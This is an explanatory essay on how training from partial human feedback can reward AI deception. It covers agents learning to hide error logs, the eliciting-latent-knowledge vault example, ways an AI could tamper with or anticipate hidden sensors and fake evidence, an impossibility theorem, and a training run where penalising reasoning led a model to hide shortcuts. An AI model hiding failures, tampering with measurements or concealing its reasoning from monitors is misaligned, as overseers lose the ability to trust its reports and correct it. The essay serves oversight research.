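*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task and pick the better one. An algorithm infers from their choices how much they value each outcome, and the AI learns to produce the outcomes with the highest inferred value. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI learns if people see only part of each attempt.

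### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to that value, and failure subtracts 5. The user sees only a log of messages, and the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. Suppose the user dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than a visible one, so that it subtracts 6 instead of 5.

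A log that shows the driver installation but has no entry for CUDA has two possible explanations, which form its consistent set. Either the agent stopped after installing the driver, which is worth 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. If the user considers these equally likely, the log's expected value is −2. A log with a visible failure looks worse, at −4, even though the hidden failure is the worst outcome.

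If half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed, the agent's options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. To prevent this, the user would have to believe that a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance (about 83 percent) of hiding a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a simulation of this example, the agents switched strategies exactly where the theory predicted.

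More suspicion from the user does not always help. Suppose only 10 percent of attempts to install CUDA succeed, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. Trying CUDA and leaving any errors visible is worth −2.5 on average. But if the user is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 to them. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that isn't worth making, because showing the errors is the best way to prove it isn't hiding a failure. With a more trusting user, it would make the attempt and hide any errors. Lang and colleagues show that if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads the agent to stop.

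A second example reverses the problem. Here a successful installation leaves no message, so the agent can skip the work and produce the same log. It can also turn on detailed messages, which prove it did the work but annoy the user. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the annoyance cancels a fifth of the installation's value to the user. If the user thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation. Otherwise it learns to produce the detailed messages. It never learns to do what the user wants, which is to install the package quietly.

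### Why training rewards appearances

The total value of everything that happens in an attempt is called its *return*. Let G(s) be the true return of a history s, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the user assigns to history s′ after observing o. If history s produces the observation o(s), its return as it looks to the user is

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

Let J be the average true return of a strategy and J_obs its average apparent return. The user overestimates some histories and underestimates others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

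J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

With enough comparisons, RLHF selects a strategy with the highest J_obs. Suppose this strategy is truly worse than the best one. It still looks at least as good, so its higher E⁺ or lower E⁻ must make up for the whole loss in true return. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, write this as an inequality:

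(E⁺ − E⁻ for the selected strategy) − (E⁺ − E⁻ for the best strategy) ≥ J(best) − J(selected).

In the first example, hiding errors loses 0.5 in true return and adds 1.5 to the user's average overestimate.

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues follows from this. If the selected strategy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal one doesn't look optimal, the selected strategy must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI looks better because the user overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the AI gives up true value so that the user underestimates it less, for example by making the pointless attempt in full view.

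The theorem holds whether or not the AI intends to deceive anyone. It assumes that a given history always produces the same observation, and that people are more likely to choose the attempt that looks better to them, especially when the difference is large. Lang and colleagues consider the second assumption an optimistic model of human choice. The problem would disappear if the user knew exactly how the agent behaved and could reason perfectly about it, but that user would have little need for the log.

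Similar failures have occurred in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes earned approval by hovering in front of it, because this looked like a grasp on video. In a 2024 experiment, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed the model had completed a checklist.

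### What feedback leaves open

The standard algorithm treats the user's choices as if the user had seen everything. If the algorithm were given the user's beliefs, it could instead apply each judgment to what the user thought had happened. A user's judgment that a silent log is worth −2 would then count as evidence about the average value of two histories.

Even so, different sets of values can have the same average. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned on error hiding. Suppose the user considers both cases equally likely, and the true value of each is 10. A user who valued success at 20 with hiding on and 0 with hiding off would also have an average of 10, and would make the same choices in every comparison. An algorithm that inferred the second set of values would train the agent to hide errors, and no amount of further feedback would correct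 it.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the *ambiguity*. It consists of all changes to the values of states that alter the returns of some histories but leave the user's expected return the same for every possible observation. If no such change exists, feedback determines the return function up to a constant that doesn't affect which strategy is best.

This can happen even if some observations have several explanations. In the quiet installation example, the user can't tell a silent success from skipped work. But the value of skipped work can be worked out from other comparisons, such as between a visible failure with the first package installed and one without it. Suppose these comparisons show that skipped work is worth 1, and the user values a silent log at 4 and believes there is a 60 percent chance that it means success. If x is the value of a silent success, then 0.6x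 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, so x is 6.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of their examples in which ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best strategy in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth and in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. These results are encouraging, but the researchers specified the simulated users' beliefs exactly.

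Nobody can write down a real person's probability for every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by *features*, the general properties a person cares about. Someone might judge a program by whether it works and whether it is easy to read. If they see some readable programs they believe work and others they believe don't, their feedback can reveal how much they value each feature. Training can then apply these values to what the programs really do, even if the person was wrong about some of the programs. If the person believes that every readable program works and no unreadable one does, their feedback can't show how much they value each feature separately.

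The algorithm can also use a richer list of features in place of the person's exact list, provided that a linear formula converts the richer features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. The richer list then *covers* those beliefs, and it can replace them if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest taking these features from the internal representations of large AI models. They present the idea as preliminary and have not tested it.

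Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods of modeling beliefs don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They give a second AI, the monitor, the full record of the agent's actions. The monitor earns a reward for pointing out deception, and a verifier checks each accusation against the record before penalizing the agent. If the verifier is accurate enough and the penalty exceeds what deception gains, neither AI can gain by being unfaithful. In tests with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26 percent more than the best alternative, and it still worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

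The monitor provides access that the user lacked. This would solve the hidden error message problem, because the instruction that discards errors is in the record. The monitor doesn't help when the record is misleading or nobody can interpret it.

### The vault and its cameras

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and two colleagues, addresses that harder case. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show under each plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond but feeds the cameras a false image, the predicted video still looks perfect.

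The AI may need to understand the false image to predict the video, so it may represent internally that the diamond is gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to tell people what it knows. The obvious method is to ask it whether the diamond is in the vault, in cases where people can check, and reward correct answers.

Two different ways of answering would earn the AI the same reward. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls them *direct translation*, which converts the AI's own understanding into human terms, and the *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world where a diamond is safe with one where a hacked camera makes a stolen diamond appear safe. The camera images are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds.

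More cameras would make tampering harder. The Alignment Research Center recommends many independent sensors but doesn't want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might defeat them all. It also thinks that continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it is dangerous.

### Holding back a sensor

A cleverer proposal is to install an extra sensor that the AI never has to predict. People would check its readings before answering questions about the vault. An AI that had learned to fool the known cameras might not tamper with this one.

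Christiano replies in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that the AI might notice the extra sensor, or guess its position from what it knows about the people who installed it. It could then predict the readings of all the sensors and give the answer a person would infer from the complete set. It wouldn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it could assume that people had seen the reading.

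A hidden camera is harder to keep secret than the random number behind a fingerprint, because it is a physical object and somebody chose its location for a reason.

People could also train the AI to predict what any sensor would show, then ask about sensors they never installed. But all its training examples would come from sensors that existed. If the AI knows that a sensor doesn't exist, a question about its readings may produce a strange answer. And if the AI would have found and altered the sensor, the altered reading is arguably the correct prediction.

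Another option is to run new experiments afterwards, perhaps with a second AI to design them. Tampering might defeat these too by altering the instruments that record the results. The second AI might also propose an experiment that tampers with the sensors and creates false evidence of a problem. People could try to rule this out by trusting only short experiments, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking signs of it.

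Christiano shows how this could fail. Suppose that after 10N + 100 steps of tampering, it takes N steps to reveal the truth. Revealing it then takes 10 steps after 200 steps of tampering, and 200 steps after 2,100. But somebody could fake signs of tampering in an untouched vault in little more than 100 steps, so the vault tampered with for 2,100 steps would look safer than the untouched one.

People might also look for plans that resemble obvious tampering, since a plan that puts a false diamond on camera could probably put an elephant there with a small change. But some plans may fail completely if changed at all. In Christiano's extreme example, the AI first commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from them.

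As Christiano himself says, these counterexamples all show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Several of them assume an AI far better at manipulating the physical world than its overseers are at understanding it. A hidden sensor could be very useful against a less capable AI.

### An impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated the central worry as a theorem and proved it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. If an AI is sufficiently capable and its observations reveal the right answer, its honest answer is also the true one, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

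An AI trained only on correct labels can still give wrong answers outside training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. One AI learns to report whether the code is correct, while another learns to report what the engineer would say. They give identical answers throughout training, so any method that judges them only by those answers can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when somebody submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

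The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The reward depends only on things the developers can observe, and matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
- The training method has no preference among AIs that perform equally well in training and remain capable elsewhere.

Such a method may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will simulate the evaluator, because honest answers would sometimes lose reward. Random mistakes do less damage, since the AI can't learn to exploit them.

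Friedl and colleagues also favor the developers by assuming that the AI divides the world into the same variables as its developers and uses the same words for them. A real AI might have concepts that no human question refers to, and it would then be unclear what an honest answer is.

The paper's title is stronger than its result. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and a developer might produce an honest AI without being able to prove it. Real training methods also favor some equally successful models over others, for example because they are easier to learn, but nobody knows whether this favors honesty. The theorem doesn't cover feedback based on the AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching. It also doesn't apply where the evaluator is always right, so developers could limit their reliance on the AI to questions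 they could check if they had to, though this gives up the knowledge that ELK was meant to obtain.

Scoring rules don't avoid the theorem, because they encourage honesty only while answers are rewarded, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires training to produce an AI that stays honest even when they aren't.

### From tampering tests to a training accident

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published benchmarks for detecting *measurement tampering*, in which an AI interferes with the measurements that are supposed to show whether it succeeded. A detector has to tell whether good measurements reflect a good outcome or interference.

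Later work looked more directly at what models know. In 2024, researchers tested ways to recover knowledge from "quirky" language models, which they had trained to give false answers in certain circumstances. A 2025 project trained language models to explain the internal activations of other models. The problem remains open, and Friedl and colleagues still ask for new benchmarks like the ones from 2023.

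Many developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which often reveals that the model is about to take a shortcut. Training can weaken this signal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its results. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

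| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had probably grown. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end as at the beginning. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

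The written reasoning had been informative because the model gained nothing by changing it. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning, the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer, and training reinforces whichever works. Google cites this run as a reason not to penalize its models' written reasoning. The same risk applies to the monitor that Li and colleagues use in training. Their guarantee requires the monitor to catch the deception in the record, and the model can earn more reward through any kind of deception the monitor regularly misses.

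Developers can protect a signal by using it only to evaluate finished models, but they still weaken it if they retrain until a model passes. Suppose 90 percent of training runs produce a dishonest model, and a held-back test catches 90 percent of the dishonest models and passes every honest one. If the developers discard each model that fails and train another, about 47 percent of the models that eventually pass will be dishonest.
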